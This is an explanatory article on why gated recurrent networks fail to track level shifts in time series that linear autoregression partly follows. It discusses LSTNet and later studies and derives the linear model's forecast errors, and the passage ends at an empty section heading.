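# Why neural sequence models lose track of level shifts that linear autoregression follows, and what this shows about out-of-distribution generalisation

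## Forecasting a series whose level changes

Time-series forecasting means predicting later values of a quantity from earlier ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from demand over the past few weeks. Linear autoregression, a classical method, forecasts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of recent values. Neural sequence models, widely used since the 2010s, take in the recent values in order and compute a forecast through many nonlinear steps. They can fit patterns that no weighted sum can, but linear autoregression copes better when a series jumps to a new mean and stays there. After such a jump, a recurrent network may keep forecasting values near the old mean, while the forecasts of a linear autoregression trained on the same data shift with the series.

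The failure is a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation, or how a model behaves on data from a different distribution than its training data. Here the right answer can be written as a formula, whereas much of the subject deals with photographs or text, where nobody can write one. The case also raises three easily confused questions: whether the network could represent the right response to a jump, whether training would lead it to that response, and whether whatever makes the linear model succeed would also hold on other series.

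### Windows and horizons

A forecaster at time $t$ has the values $y_1, \dots, y_t$ and wants to predict $y_{t+k}$, where the horizon $k$ is the number of steps ahead. Most models use only the last $q$ values, called the window. In *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks*, Lai, Chang and colleagues (2018) use the standard setup, called rolling forecasting. Their model forecasts $y_{t+k}$ from the window $(y_{t-q+1}, \dots, y_t)$. One step later, the window drops its oldest value and adds $y_{t+1}$, and the model forecasts again. They tried horizons from 3 to 24 steps and windows from 1 to 512 values.

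One way to forecast several steps ahead is to train a model directly for the horizon of interest, as they did. The other is to make a one-step forecast, put it into the window as if it were an observation, and repeat, so that an error in the first step feeds into all the later ones.

As the input window rolls forward, values from after a change in the series enter it one at a time. Suppose a model makes one-step forecasts from a window of 24 values, and the series jumps at time $\tau$. The forecast of $y_\tau$ uses 24 old values, the forecast of $y_{\tau+1}$ uses 23 old values and one new one, and from $y_{\tau+24}$ onwards the window contains only new values. If the forecasts are still at the old mean by then, the cause cannot be a lack of new values in the window.

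### Level, scale and stationarity

The level of a series is the mean around which it fluctuates over some stretch of time. Its scale is the size of its values or fluctuations, which changes when something multiplies the series by a constant. A level shift is a lasting jump in the level that leaves the pattern around it alone; a scale change is a lasting multiplication. Five values are enough to show the difference:

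| | Values | Mean | Deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98, 103, 101, 97, 101 | 100 | −2, 3, 1, −3, 1 |
| Level shift of 50 | 148, 153, 151, 147, 151 | 150 | −2, 3, 1, −3, 1 |
| Scale change by 1.5 | 147, 154.5, 151.5, 145.5, 151.5 | 150 | −3, 4.5, 1.5, −4.5, 1.5 |

Both changes take the mean to 150, so the mean alone does not distinguish them. Some papers also mix up the terms. Lai and colleagues, for example, use "scale changing" to describe a simulation in which they raise the mean of the random noise in steps, which is a series of level shifts in the terms above. Econometricians call a level shift a "location shift".

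A series without such changes is stationary. *On the Stationarity of Autoregressive Neural Network Models* (Leisch, Trapletti and Hornik, 1998) gives the two standard definitions. A series is weakly stationary if its mean and covariances do not depend on time, and strictly stationary if its whole distribution does not. A level shift changes the mean, so a series with one is neither weakly nor strictly stationary.

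Real series often shift level. Balke (1991), in *Detecting Level Shifts in Time Series*, reports that he and Fomby had examined fifteen macroeconomic series and found outliers or level shifts in almost every one. In monthly counts of car drivers killed or seriously injured in the United Kingdom from 1969 to 1984, his procedure found a downward shift of 0.199 in the logarithm of the series, about 18 per cent, at January 1983, the month before a seat belt law took effect. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, call unanticipated shifts of this kind the main cause of economic forecast failure.

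### The linear model and the running example

An autoregression of order $p$, or AR($p$), describes a series by

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \phi_2 y_{t-2} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $c$ is a constant, each $\phi_i$ is the weight on the value $i$ steps back, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with mean zero. The forecast of $y_t$ is the same expression without the noise. Leisch and colleagues note that if the equation is true, this forecast is the average of $y_t$ given its recent past, and no other forecast has a lower expected squared error. Fitting means choosing $c$ and the weights to minimise the sum of squared one-step errors over the training data. This is ordinary least-squares regression, which has an exact solution. After fitting, $c$ and the weights stay fixed, and only the window of past values changes from one forecast to the next.

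MathWorks' *Autoregressive Model* gives the mean of a stationary autoregression as $c/(1-\phi_1-\dots-\phi_p)$, so the series' level depends on the weights $\phi_i$ as well as the constant $c$.

One artificial series will serve as the running example. It is an AR(1), with coefficient 0.9, mean 100 and standard deviation 5. The constant must then be $100 \times (1-0.9) = 10$:

$$y_t = 10 + 0.9\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t .$$

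The noise has standard deviation $5\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, about 2.18. If the series stands at 105, its expected next value is 104.5, then 104.05, and so on back towards 100. At time $\tau$ the mean jumps to 150 and everything else stays the same. The cleanest way to write that is to split the series into a level $m_t$ and a deviation $u_t$:

$$y_t = m_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = 0.9\,u_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

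with $m_t = 100$ before $\tau$ and $m_t = 150$ from $\tau$ on. Balke uses the same form in his analysis.

About 95 per cent of values lie between 90 and 110 before the jump and between 140 and 160 after it. The new mean is ten standard deviations above the old one, so the training data contain almost nothing like the later inputs.

All the training data come from before the jump. This assumption strongly affects the linear model, because a level shift inside the training data looks like strong persistence. Values on one side of the overall mean tend to follow others on the same side. Balke showed that a shift in the sample raises the least-squares estimate of an AR(1) coefficient, and that larger shifts raise it more. If the jump came exactly halfway through a long training sample, the estimate in the running example would be about 0.996 instead of 0.9.

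### The gated recurrent unit

A recurrent network goes through the window one value at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state, as a summary of what has come so far. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a particular rule for updating that state. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it for translating English into French. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, tested it on music and speech and wrote it in the form below, apart from the constant vectors $b$, which Lai and colleagues include:

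$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\big)$$
$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The input at time $t$ is $x_t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, a vector of perhaps 50 to 200 numbers. The subscripted matrices $W$ and $U$ hold the weights. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to one between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

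The third line computes a candidate for the new state, $\tilde h_t$, from the current input and the old state. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate, and the update gate $z_t$ sets how far the state moves towards the candidate. If an entry is 0.2 in the old state and 0.8 in the candidate, and its update gate is 0.25, the new entry is $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.35$. The simplest design produces a forecast with a linear output layer, $\hat y_{t+k} = w^\top h_t + d$, which has its own weights $w$ and constant $d$.

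Papers on the GRU differ in two ways that can confuse readers. Cho and colleagues multiply the old state by the update gate instead of the candidate, so a gate near 1 means "keep" in their paper and "replace" in the later one, but this is only a difference in notation. Lai and colleagues changed the function itself by replacing $\tanh$ with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, a)$, because it gave them more reliable results. ReLU has no upper limit, so the limits of $\tanh$ can explain a GRU's failure only if the experimenters used the $\tanh$ version.

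No formula gives the best weights for a GRU, so it is usually trained by gradient descent. This method computes the forecast errors on a batch of training windows, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. Training can minimise the same squared error as for the autoregression. Lai and colleagues also allowed the absolute error, and chose between the two using a validation set, a stretch of data held back from training.

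After training, the network's weights stay fixed, as the linear model's do, so the network updates its hidden state by the same rule at every input. Practitioners commonly rescale the inputs by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation, which also stay fixed. In the running example, 105 then enters the network as 1 and 150 as 10. Refitting either model on data from after the jump would be a different, easier test.

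### Moved inputs or a changed rule

New data can differ from a model's training data in the inputs or in the rule that links past to future. If only the inputs change, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift, a model with the right rule needs no correction. If the rule changes, which they call concept drift, even a model that describes the old data perfectly gives wrong forecasts.

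A level shift can be described as a change in the rule or as a change in the inputs. If the rule in the running example is $y_t = 10 + 0.9\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, with the 10 as part of it, then the rule has changed. A series that obeyed this equation could not stay at 150, because its expected next values would be 145, 140.5 and 136.45, and they would keep falling towards 100. To hold a mean of 150, the constant has to become 15. But if the rule is that nine tenths of today's deviation from the current level remains tomorrow, it holds both before and after the jump, and only the level and the inputs have changed.

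The two readings share the same data and differ only in whether one meant the constant to hold. Clements and Hendry argue more generally that whether a structural break occurs depends as much on the model as on the process behind the data. In their example, an AR($p$) with fixed parameters has a break when the process changes, while a model with extra terms that switch on at the date of the change has constant parameters throughout and therefore no break. However, one has to know that date to write down the second model.

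Data from a single level fit both rules equally well, so they cannot settle which one was meant. A network that stays near 100 may therefore be applying the rule it learned. Calling 150 the right answer assumes that patterns around the level carry over but the level itself does not. That assumption is often sensible for electricity demand or road casualties, but it would be a poor one for body temperature.

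It also matters whether the level shifts suddenly or gradually. In the running example, the whole series moves up by 50 at once. If instead the constant went from 10 to 15, the mean would climb through 105, 109.5 and 113.55, and would take 22 steps to come within 5 of its new value. The shift in the simulation by Lai and colleagues is gradual in this way, because they shift the noise and the recursion spreads the change over time.

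### The first error and the later ones

The forecast of the first value after the jump uses a window of values from before it. In the running example, that forecast is near 100 and the outcome is near 150, so every method misses by about 50. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, state more generally that no method is robust to an unanticipated break that comes after the forecast is made, although some devices protect against a break that came before it. A longer horizon produces more of these errors. With hourly data and forecasts 24 hours ahead, the forecasts of the first 24 values at the new level were all made before the jump.

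Only advance information could help, and sometimes it exists. Balke describes an earlier model of the British casualty figures that allowed for an anticipatory effect in the month before the seat belt law. Clements and Hendry mention early figures for some components of an economic total. A model whose only input is the past of the series has no such information.

Once the first new value is in the window, the forecaster has evidence of a change, but not yet of what kind. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, distinguish four kinds of event. An additive outlier disturbs a single observation, as a recording error would. A temporary change fades at a steady rate, for which they suggest a factor of 0.7 per step. An innovational outlier is one very large noise term that then works its way through the autoregression. A level shift is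 permanent. They show that for an event at the very last observation, the four are impossible to tell apart from the data. If the running example stood at exactly 100 and the next value was 150, the expected path from there would be:

| Event | At the event | 1 step later | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Temporary change | 150 | 135 | 124.5 | 108.4 | 101.4 |
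| Innovational outlier | 150 | 145 | 140.5 | 129.5 | 117.4 |
| Level shift | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

A cautious forecast between 100 and 150 is therefore defensible for a step or two after a jump, so the second error is weak evidence against any model. By the tenth step, the paths are far apart relative to the noise of about 2.18 per step, and a forecast near 100 can no longer be justified as cautious.

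That later errors really are avoidable takes only a crude method to show. Let the forecast be the last observed value. It misses the jump by about 50 like everything else, but at the next step its average error is already back to zero, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2.24. A forecaster who knew the new level and the true coefficient would do only slightly better, at 2.18. (The price comes with an additive outlier, where repeating the last value means missing by 50 twice.)

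No one-step method can achieve an error below 2.18 on this series. The minimum error rises with the forecast horizon, to 4.69 at ten steps and towards 5 beyond that, because today's deviation from the level becomes less useful for predicting later values. When the window holds only values near 150 and a model still misses by several times the minimum error, always in the same direction, the cause must be the function it learned in training.

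## The experiments that showed the failure

The usual source for the claim is a paper that Lai and colleagues released in 2017 and published in 2018. It introduced LSTNet (Long- and Short-term Time-series Network), a forecasting network with a built-in linear autoregression. To justify the linear part, they presented a simulation, a plot of one electricity series, and tests in which they removed parts of the network one at a time. They also compared a plain GRU with a plain autoregression on four real datasets, with more mixed results.

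### LSTNet and its linear part

LSTNet forecasts many related series at once, such as the hourly electricity use of 321 customers. A convolutional layer first slides a set of filters along the window of recent values to detect short patterns across the series. The filter outputs then enter two recurrent layers, a GRU and a GRU with skip connections. The second GRU updates its hidden state from the state a fixed number of steps back instead of from the previous one. With hourly data and a skip of 24, the state for nine o'clock today builds directly on the state for nine o'clock yesterday, which makes a daily pattern easier to learn. A final layer combines both outputs into one number per series.

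The autoregression runs beside all this and works on the raw values. For series $i$, the complete forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+k,\,i} = N_i(\text{window}) + b + \sum_{j=0}^{q-1} w_j\, y_{t-j,\,i},$$

where $N_i$ is the output of the network. All the series share the same weights $w_j$ and constant $b$. Gradient descent trains both parts together to reduce the error of their sum, so the weights need not be the ones that least squares would choose for an autoregression on its own.

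Lai and colleagues added the autoregressive part because of what they call a major drawback of neural networks, that "the scale of outputs is not sensitive to the scale of inputs". They attribute this to the nonlinearity of the convolutional and recurrent layers. Nonlinearity cannot be the whole explanation, because some nonlinear functions are sensitive to scale. ReLU, for instance, doubles its output when its input doubles, and LSTNet uses it in both the convolutional layer and the GRUs. If the network part is insensitive to scale, the cause must lie in the gates, the constants or the trained weights.

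### The simulation

To test the idea on data they controlled, Lai and colleagues generated an artificial autoregression. They drew $p$ weights independently from a standard normal distribution and computed

$$x_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i\, x_{t-i} + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim N\big(\lfloor t/T \rfloor\, \mu_0,\; 1\big).$$

The expression $\lfloor t/T \rfloor$ is the number of complete blocks of $T$ steps that have passed. The noise therefore has mean 0 in the first block, $\mu_0$ in the second, $2\mu_0$ in the third and so on, while its standard deviation stays at 1. A plain GRU and LSTNet were trained on the earlier part of the series and then forecast the later part.

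Suppose $p = 1$, the weight is 0.9 and $\mu_0 = 1$. The level is the noise mean divided by $1 - 0.9$, so it is 0, 10, 20 and 30 in the first four blocks. If training ends after the third block, the test values lie around 30, higher than almost anything in the training data. With a weight of −0.5, the same steps in the noise mean would raise the level by only 0.67 each time. The size of the level shifts depends on the random draw of the weights as well as on $\mu_0$.

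In the graph of the results, both models reproduce the training part well. In the test part, the GRU fails to follow the rising series, and LSTNet fits it much better. Lai and colleagues do not give values for $p$, $\mu_0$ or $T$, so readers cannot work out how far the test values lay beyond the training range. They also do not report error figures or say whether they repeated the experiment with other weights.

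### Weak points of the design

The simulation contains only level shifts, although the paper refers to changing scale. It therefore does not show how either model would respond if the whole series were multiplied by a constant.

The training part also contains steps if it is longer than one block, as the description of a pattern that both models memorised suggests. The GRU had therefore handled level shifts in training, but it had not trained on values as high as those in the test part. It could react to a jump, but only within the range it had trained on. The steps probably helped the linear part as well. They would tend to raise its coefficients, as in Balke's analysis, and a model with higher coefficients follows later shifts more closely. An autoregression trained on a single level, as in the running example, would not have this advantage.

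The simulation also does not test an autoregression on its own. LSTNet, which performed best, has a convolutional layer, skip connections and a linear part that the GRU lacks. The linear part is probably why LSTNet did better, since it is the only one of the three that passes raw values straight to the forecast. But the experiment does not isolate the linear part's effect or show that a linear model alone would have done as well.

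The random weights are a problem too, because many draws produce a series that explodes. With $p = 1$ the series is stable only if the weight lies between −1 and 1, and a standard normal number falls outside that range 31.7 per cent of the time. With $p = 2$, stability requires $w_2 > -1$, $w_1 + w_2 < 1$ and $w_2 - w_1 < 1$, which together mark out a triangle. The chance of landing inside it is

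$$\int_{-1}^{1} \varphi(v)\,\big[2\Phi(1-v) - 1\big]\,dv \approx 0.422,$$

where $v$ stands for $w_2$, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. So about 57.8 per cent of draws explode. Longer windows are worse. For $p = 24$, the weights must sum to less than 1, and so must the same weights with alternating signs; these two conditions alone rule out about two thirds of draws, and there are others.

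An explosive series grows too quickly to look like a staircase. With a single weight of 1.2, any deviation is multiplied by about 83 million in 100 steps. Lai and colleagues must have done something to get a usable series, perhaps drawing again until one looked right or shrinking the weights, but they do not say what. This matters because the weights they kept determine both how large the level shifts were and how well an autoregression could follow them.

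### Removing parts of the network

The removal tests used real data on solar power output from 137 plants in Alabama, road occupancy from 862 sensors on freeways around San Francisco, and the electricity use of the 321 customers. Lai and colleagues trained three reduced versions of LSTNet, one without its skip connections, one without its convolutional layer, and one without its autoregression. They adjusted the size of the hidden layers to give each version about as many parameters as the full network, so that a difference in size would not explain a worse result.

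Removing the autoregression from LSTNet caused the largest loss of accuracy on most of the datasets. Removing either of the other parts greatly reduced accuracy on only some of them. The results appear as bar charts without numerical values. They are good evidence that the linear part improves LSTNet, but weaker evidence about why. Lai and colleagues think it helps because it is robust to changes of scale. It could also help in ordinary stretches with no shift, because the next value usually resembles the last few and an autoregression needs only a handful of weights to pass those on. An error averaged over the whole test period mixes the two effects. Separating them would require measuring the errors after level shifts on their own.

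The LSTNet paper plots 24-hour-ahead forecasts for a single electricity customer over 5,000 hours. The customer's consumption suddenly rises near hour 1000. The full LSTNet follows the rise, but the version without the autoregression does not react properly. The test data are the last fifth of 26,304 hours, about 5,260 hours, so the plot probably shows most of the test period and the jump probably came after training had ended. Errors in the first 24 hours after the jump are unavoidable, because those forecasts were made before it happened, but the plot continues for about 4,000 hours after the jump.

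In some ways this is better evidence than the simulation, because the jump is real and the two networks differ mainly in whether they have a linear part. The network that failed had ReLU in its GRUs, so the upper limit of $\tanh$ cannot have held its forecasts down. Still, the evidence comes from one customer out of 321, whom the authors picked to illustrate their point.

### The plain GRU against the plain autoregression

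The benchmark results include a GRU and an autoregression, each tested on its own. Lai and colleagues measured the root relative squared error, which is a model's root squared error on the test data divided by that of a constant forecast at the test mean. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than the constant forecast. They trained on the first 60 per cent of each dataset, chose settings on the next 20 per cent, and tested on the rest.

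On solar power and road traffic, the GRU beat the autoregression at every horizon. The gap was largest for solar power 24 steps ahead, where the GRU scored 0.4852 and the autoregression 0.8699. Both kinds of series have strong daily cycles and fixed bounds. Road occupancy always lies between 0 and 1, and a solar plant's output lies between zero and its capacity. The other two datasets, electricity and the daily exchange rates of eight countries from 1990 to 2016, are more relevant to level shifts. The exchange rates have no fixed level to return to.

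| Dataset | Horizon | Autoregression | Linear model with all series as inputs | GRU | LSTNet with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 3 hours | 0.0995 | 0.1467 | 0.1102 | 0.0864 |
| | 6 hours | 0.1035 | 0.1419 | 0.1144 | 0.0931 |
| | 12 hours | 0.1050 | 0.2129 | 0.1183 | 0.1007 |
| | 24 hours | 0.1054 | 0.1280 | 0.1295 | 0.1007 |
| Exchange rates | 3 days | 0.0228 | 0.0184 | 0.0192 | 0.0226 |
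| | 6 days | 0.0279 | 0.0274 | 0.0264 | 0.0280 |
| | 12 days | 0.0353 | 0.0419 | 0.0408 | 0.0356 |
| | 24 days | 0.0445 | 0.0675 | 0.0626 | 0.0449 |

On exchange rates, the GRU's error was 16 per cent lower than the autoregression's at three days and 5 per cent lower at six, but 16 per cent higher at 12 days and 41 per cent higher at 24. A network whose forecasts stayed near old levels would do badly at every horizon once the rates had moved away from them, so the short-horizon results are hard to reconcile with a general inability to follow a moving series. The score pools all eight currencies, so the GRU may still have failed on one that moved unusually far.

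The autoregression beat the GRU on electricity at all four horizons, but this may not support the claim, because the two models had different inputs. The autoregression forecast each customer from that customer's own past, whereas the GRU took in all 321 series. It is fairer to compare the GRU with the linear model that also takes in all the series, which Lai and colleagues fitted with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The GRU beat that model at three of the four horizons on both datasets. Lai and colleagues suggest that the extra inputs led to overfitting, meaning that the models fitted chance patterns in the training data. Much of the simple autoregression's success here may therefore come from having few inputs rather than from being linear.

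On exchange rates, LSTNet's scores are within about 1 per cent of the autoregression's at every horizon, so its linear part was probably producing nearly all of the forecast.

### Later tests of the linear part

*A Memory-Network Based Solution for Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2018) repeats this explanation and adds the same kind of autoregression to a different network. *DeepAR* (2017), which describes a recurrent forecaster from about the same time as LSTNet, raises a similar concern. The network's inputs and outputs both grow with the size of the values in a series, but the nonlinear functions between them have "a limited operating range". *DeepAR* therefore divides each series by its own scale factor before the network and multiplies the output by that factor afterwards. This addresses differences in size between series, such as products that sell in very different quantities,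 but not a shift within a series.

Nobody appears to have repeated the original simulation and published error figures for a plain recurrent network and a stand-alone autoregression. The closest outside check of the added linear part is in *Autoregressive Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network for Univariate and Multivariate Time Series Prediction* (Maggiolo and Spanakis, 2019). Its network combines convolutional layers, three GRUs and a linear regression on the last five values. The paper compares the network with and without the regression on 80 artificial series of 120 steps each, with varying trends and cycles. Without the regression, the network followed the slope of a trend noticeably less well, and its errors on the cycles grew quickly as it forecast further ahead. Like the original simulation, this test produced a graph but no error figures. A trend also differs from a level shift,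 though both take a series out of its old range.

On real data, Maggiolo and Spanakis report lower errors for linear models than for plain recurrent ones. For one-step forecasts of daily temperatures in Melbourne, a deep GRU had a squared error 68 per cent higher than that of ARIMA, a family of linear models that extends autoregression; for sunspot numbers, its error was four and a half times as high. An LSTM (long short-term memory), an older recurrent cell with gates much like the GRU's, came within 15 per cent of ARIMA on both. These results provide little evidence about unseen levels, because Maggiolo and Spanakis used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set while the model trains on the rest. In at least four of the five rounds, the training data included values from after the test period.

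### Networks that meet a shift after training

Miao, Yang and Cai (2026), in *AdaptLSTM*, tested networks on a change that was absent from their training data. They trained the networks to forecast the load on Alibaba's cloud machines four steps ahead from the last twelve minutes, then multiplied the values by 1.5 halfway through the test period. They kept one copy of each network frozen and updated another with a small training step after every new observation. Under the sudden change, the mean absolute error was 0.1746 for the frozen GRU and 0.1634 for the updated one. The corresponding errors were 0.1866 and 0.1635 for an LSTM. They were 0.1777 and 0.1607 for a transformer, which relates all the positions in a window to one another instead of processing them in order, so the problem was not limited to recurrent networks.

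On a second Alibaba dataset the gap was far larger, at 0.1289 for a frozen LSTM against 0.0182 for one that received updates. Both copies were tested on the same enlarged values, so larger numbers alone cannot explain the sevenfold difference. Miao and colleagues also found almost no natural drift in that dataset, which leaves the artificial change as the likely cause. This is strong evidence that frozen recurrent networks can respond badly to a change they did not train on. However, the experiment did not include a frozen linear model, so it cannot show that linearity would have helped. It also tested a change of scale, whereas the original simulation used a level shift.

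The cleanest design for isolating the effect of a level shift comes from Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*. They generated panels of 300 artificial monthly series, each with 144 values, then regenerated them from the same random seeds with one level shift added. The shift was three times the typical standard deviation of the series. The two versions were identical up to the shift, so any difference between their forecast errors must come from it. They moved the shift to various positions, repeated each test with five sets of series, and forecast the last 18 values of every series.

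The experiments compared three methods. NHITS, the neural method, is a feed-forward network (one without a recurrent state), and it had a window of 18 values. A shift inside the window made its forecasts much worse, but a shift further back made almost no difference. AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing, tracks the level as a running average weighted towards recent values. It handled a shift six steps before the forecast far better than NHITS did. The third method, which repeated the value from the same month a year earlier, failed only when the shift fell within the last year.

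The NHITS result shows that a network does not have to stay at the old level once its window contains only new values. The test is milder than the frozen GRU one, though. In their main experiments, Sprangers and colleagues standardised the inputs using each series' own history, which here would include values from after an earlier shift. Their comparison also includes neither a recurrent network nor a plain autoregression.

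Results on real price series conflict. *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks* (Schlueter, Pappert and Neumann, 2024) tests forecasts of European gas prices through the turmoil of 2022. Each forecast was an interval meant to contain the next price with a stated probability. During the shock, a linear model with changing volatility did well, a simple feed-forward network matched it, and an LSTM did worse. Schlueter and colleagues suspect that the LSTM had too little data. Its poor result need not mean that its forecasts lagged behind the price level, because the shock changed the volatility of prices as well as their trend, and a correctly centred interval can still fail if it is too narrow.

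In a study of corn futures by Brignoli, Varacca and colleagues (2024), by contrast, LSTMs consistently beat classical time-series models, especially at longer horizons, where the GRU had lost on exchange rates. They conclude that LSTMs can handle structural breaks automatically. But a break puts a network in the same position as the GRU in the simulation only if it takes the price outside the range of the training data, and not every break does.

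### When training includes the change

Networks can forecast better than linear models when the training data already include the change. In *Impact of Structural Break Location on Forecasting Accuracy*, Aser and Firuzan (2022) simulated an AR(2) process with weights 0.65 and 0.25 and a constant of 5. They multiplied its mean by 3, 5 or 10, starting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a training sample of about 990 values, and repeated the simulation 5,000 times. With a break in the sample, a small feed-forward network forecast more accurately than ARIMA or exponential smoothing, most clearly for large breaks and long horizons.

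The parameters imply a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 1.9 before the break, so even the smallest break, to a mean of 150, was a jump of more than 50 standard deviations. The network still performed best, although its hidden units used the logistic function, which flattens out for large inputs. However, it had at least 247 training values from the new level and only had to forecast at that level, so the experiment did not test whether it could follow the series to a level absent from its training data.

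*Markovian RNN* (Ilhan, Karaahmetoglu and colleagues, 2020) tested series in which the weights of the autoregression changed but the mean did not, and a recurrent network again beat the linear model. In one series, each value was the previous one plus noise for 500 steps, then −0.9 times the previous one plus noise for the next 500, alternating for 5,000 steps. A plain recurrent network with $\tanh$ units had a root mean squared error of 0.193, against 0.333 for ARIMA; the noise alone accounts for 0.1. In a second series, which switched between two sets of three weights at random times, the network's error was 0.146 and ARIMA's was 0.183. Both rules occurred many times in the network's training data, and it could identify the current rule from recent values, whereas an autoregression with fixed weights has to apply a single compromise to both.

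## What a linear autoregression does when the level moves

A fitted autoregression has a fixed constant and fixed weights, so we can calculate exactly how it responds to a level shift. The response depends mainly on the sum of the weights. When that sum is below 1, as it is for any series that returns to a fixed mean, the forecast follows only part of the shift.

### The coefficient sum

Let $S = \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_p$ be the coefficient sum, and suppose that all the training data fluctuate around one mean $m$. Least squares makes the average forecast over the training data equal the average outcome, so in a long sample $m = c + Sm$, and therefore

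$$c = (1-S)\,m .$$

Now the series jumps by $d$ and stays there. Once the window contains only values from after the jump, those values average $m+d$, and the average forecast is

$$(1-S)\,m + S\,(m+d) = m + S\,d .$$

The outcomes average $m+d$, so the forecast is off by $(1-S)\,d$ on average. This error does not shrink with time, because the constant and the weights stay fixed. While the window still contains values from before the shift, the forecast moves by only $d$ times the sum of the weights on the new values. An AR(2) with weights 0.65 and 0.25 follows 65 per cent of the shift after one new value and 90 per cent after two or more.

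In the running example, $S = 0.9$, $m = 100$ and $d = 50$, so the average one-step forecast after the jump is 145, while the true level is 150.

An error of 5 is a tenth of the error of a network that stayed at 100, but it is large compared with the unavoidable noise, which has a standard deviation of 2.18. Adding a constant miss of 5 to that noise raises the root mean squared error to 5.45, two and a half times the minimum. On a graph of a series that has just jumped by 50, a gap of 5 would hardly show, so readers cannot tell from plots like those in the LSTNet paper whether a model follows the whole shift or nine tenths of it.

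### Longer horizons

For an AR(1), each further step ahead multiplies the distance from the old mean by $\phi$ again. The forecast $h$ steps ahead is therefore $m + \phi^h d$ on average, with an error of

$$(1-\phi^h)\,d .$$

The same factor appears in the more general formula that Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, derive for forecasts made some time after a shift. Theirs has further terms for errors in the estimated mean and coefficient. In the running example, the error grows quickly with the horizon:

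| Steps ahead | Average forecast (true level 150) | Average error | Smallest possible error (standard deviation) | Root mean squared error of repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145.0 | 5.0 | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 136.5 | 13.6 | 3.42 | 3.68 |
| 6 | 126.6 | 23.4 | 4.24 | 4.84 |
| 12 | 114.1 | 35.9 | 4.80 | 5.99 |
| 24 | 104.0 | 46.0 | 4.98 | 6.78 |

At 24 steps the linear forecast is 104, and that number alone doesn't distinguish the linear model from a recurrent network stuck near its training mean. Training a separate model for each horizon doesn't change these forecasts. A regression of $y_{t+12}$ on $y_t$ has slope $0.9^{12} = 0.28$ and gives the same forecast of 114.

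When an autoregression has more than one weight, their sum determines how much of a shift the forecast follows at one step, but not at later steps. The AR(2) above has the same sum as the AR(1) in the running example, but at twelve steps it follows 37 per cent of a shift, compared with 28 per cent for the AR(1). The AR(2) puts some of its weight on an older value, so its forecast decays more slowly.

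### Exact responses to shifts and to changes of scale

If $S = 1$, the error is zero for a shift of any size and at any horizon, and the fitted constant is also zero. The simplest case is repeating the last value, which is also the best possible forecast for a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus noise. A random walk has no mean to return to. Stock points out in the handbook chapter *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends* that a shift in the mean of such a series amounts to one outlying noise term.

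This probably explains the exchange-rate results in the LSTNet paper. Exchange rates behave much like random walks, so the coefficients of an autoregression fitted to them should sum to very close to 1. When forecasting 24 days ahead, an AR(1) with $\phi = 0.999$ still follows 98 per cent of a shift, and this was the horizon at which the plain GRU did worst relative to the autoregression.

When the scale changes instead, the forecast error depends on the constant. Multiplying every value in the window by $a$ also multiplies the forecast of a linear model without a constant by $a$, whatever its weights are. With a constant $c$, the forecast misses by $(a-1)\,c$, which equals $(a-1)(1-S)\,m$. Multiplying the running example by 1.5 therefore gives an average error of 5, the same as adding 50 to it. A linear model follows both level shifts and changes of scale exactly only if its weights sum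 to 1 and its constant is zero.

Leaving out the constant can also change the weights. If one fits the running example as $y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1}$ on the raw values, the line has to pass through the origin and through a cloud of points centred on 100, and its slope is

$$\frac{m^2 + \phi\,\sigma^2}{m^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{10{,}022.5}{10{,}025} \approx 0.99975,$$

where $\sigma = 5$ is the standard deviation of the series. After the jump this model forecasts 149.96. Before the jump it was only slightly less accurate than the correct model, with an error of 2.24 against 2.18. But if one subtracts the training mean from the data first, as is common practice, the slope returns to 0.9 and the forecast to 145, because the subtracted mean does the work of a constant. Two people could fit "a linear model without a constant" to the same data and get opposite answers about whether it follows level shifts.

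### Steps in the noise and breaks in the training data

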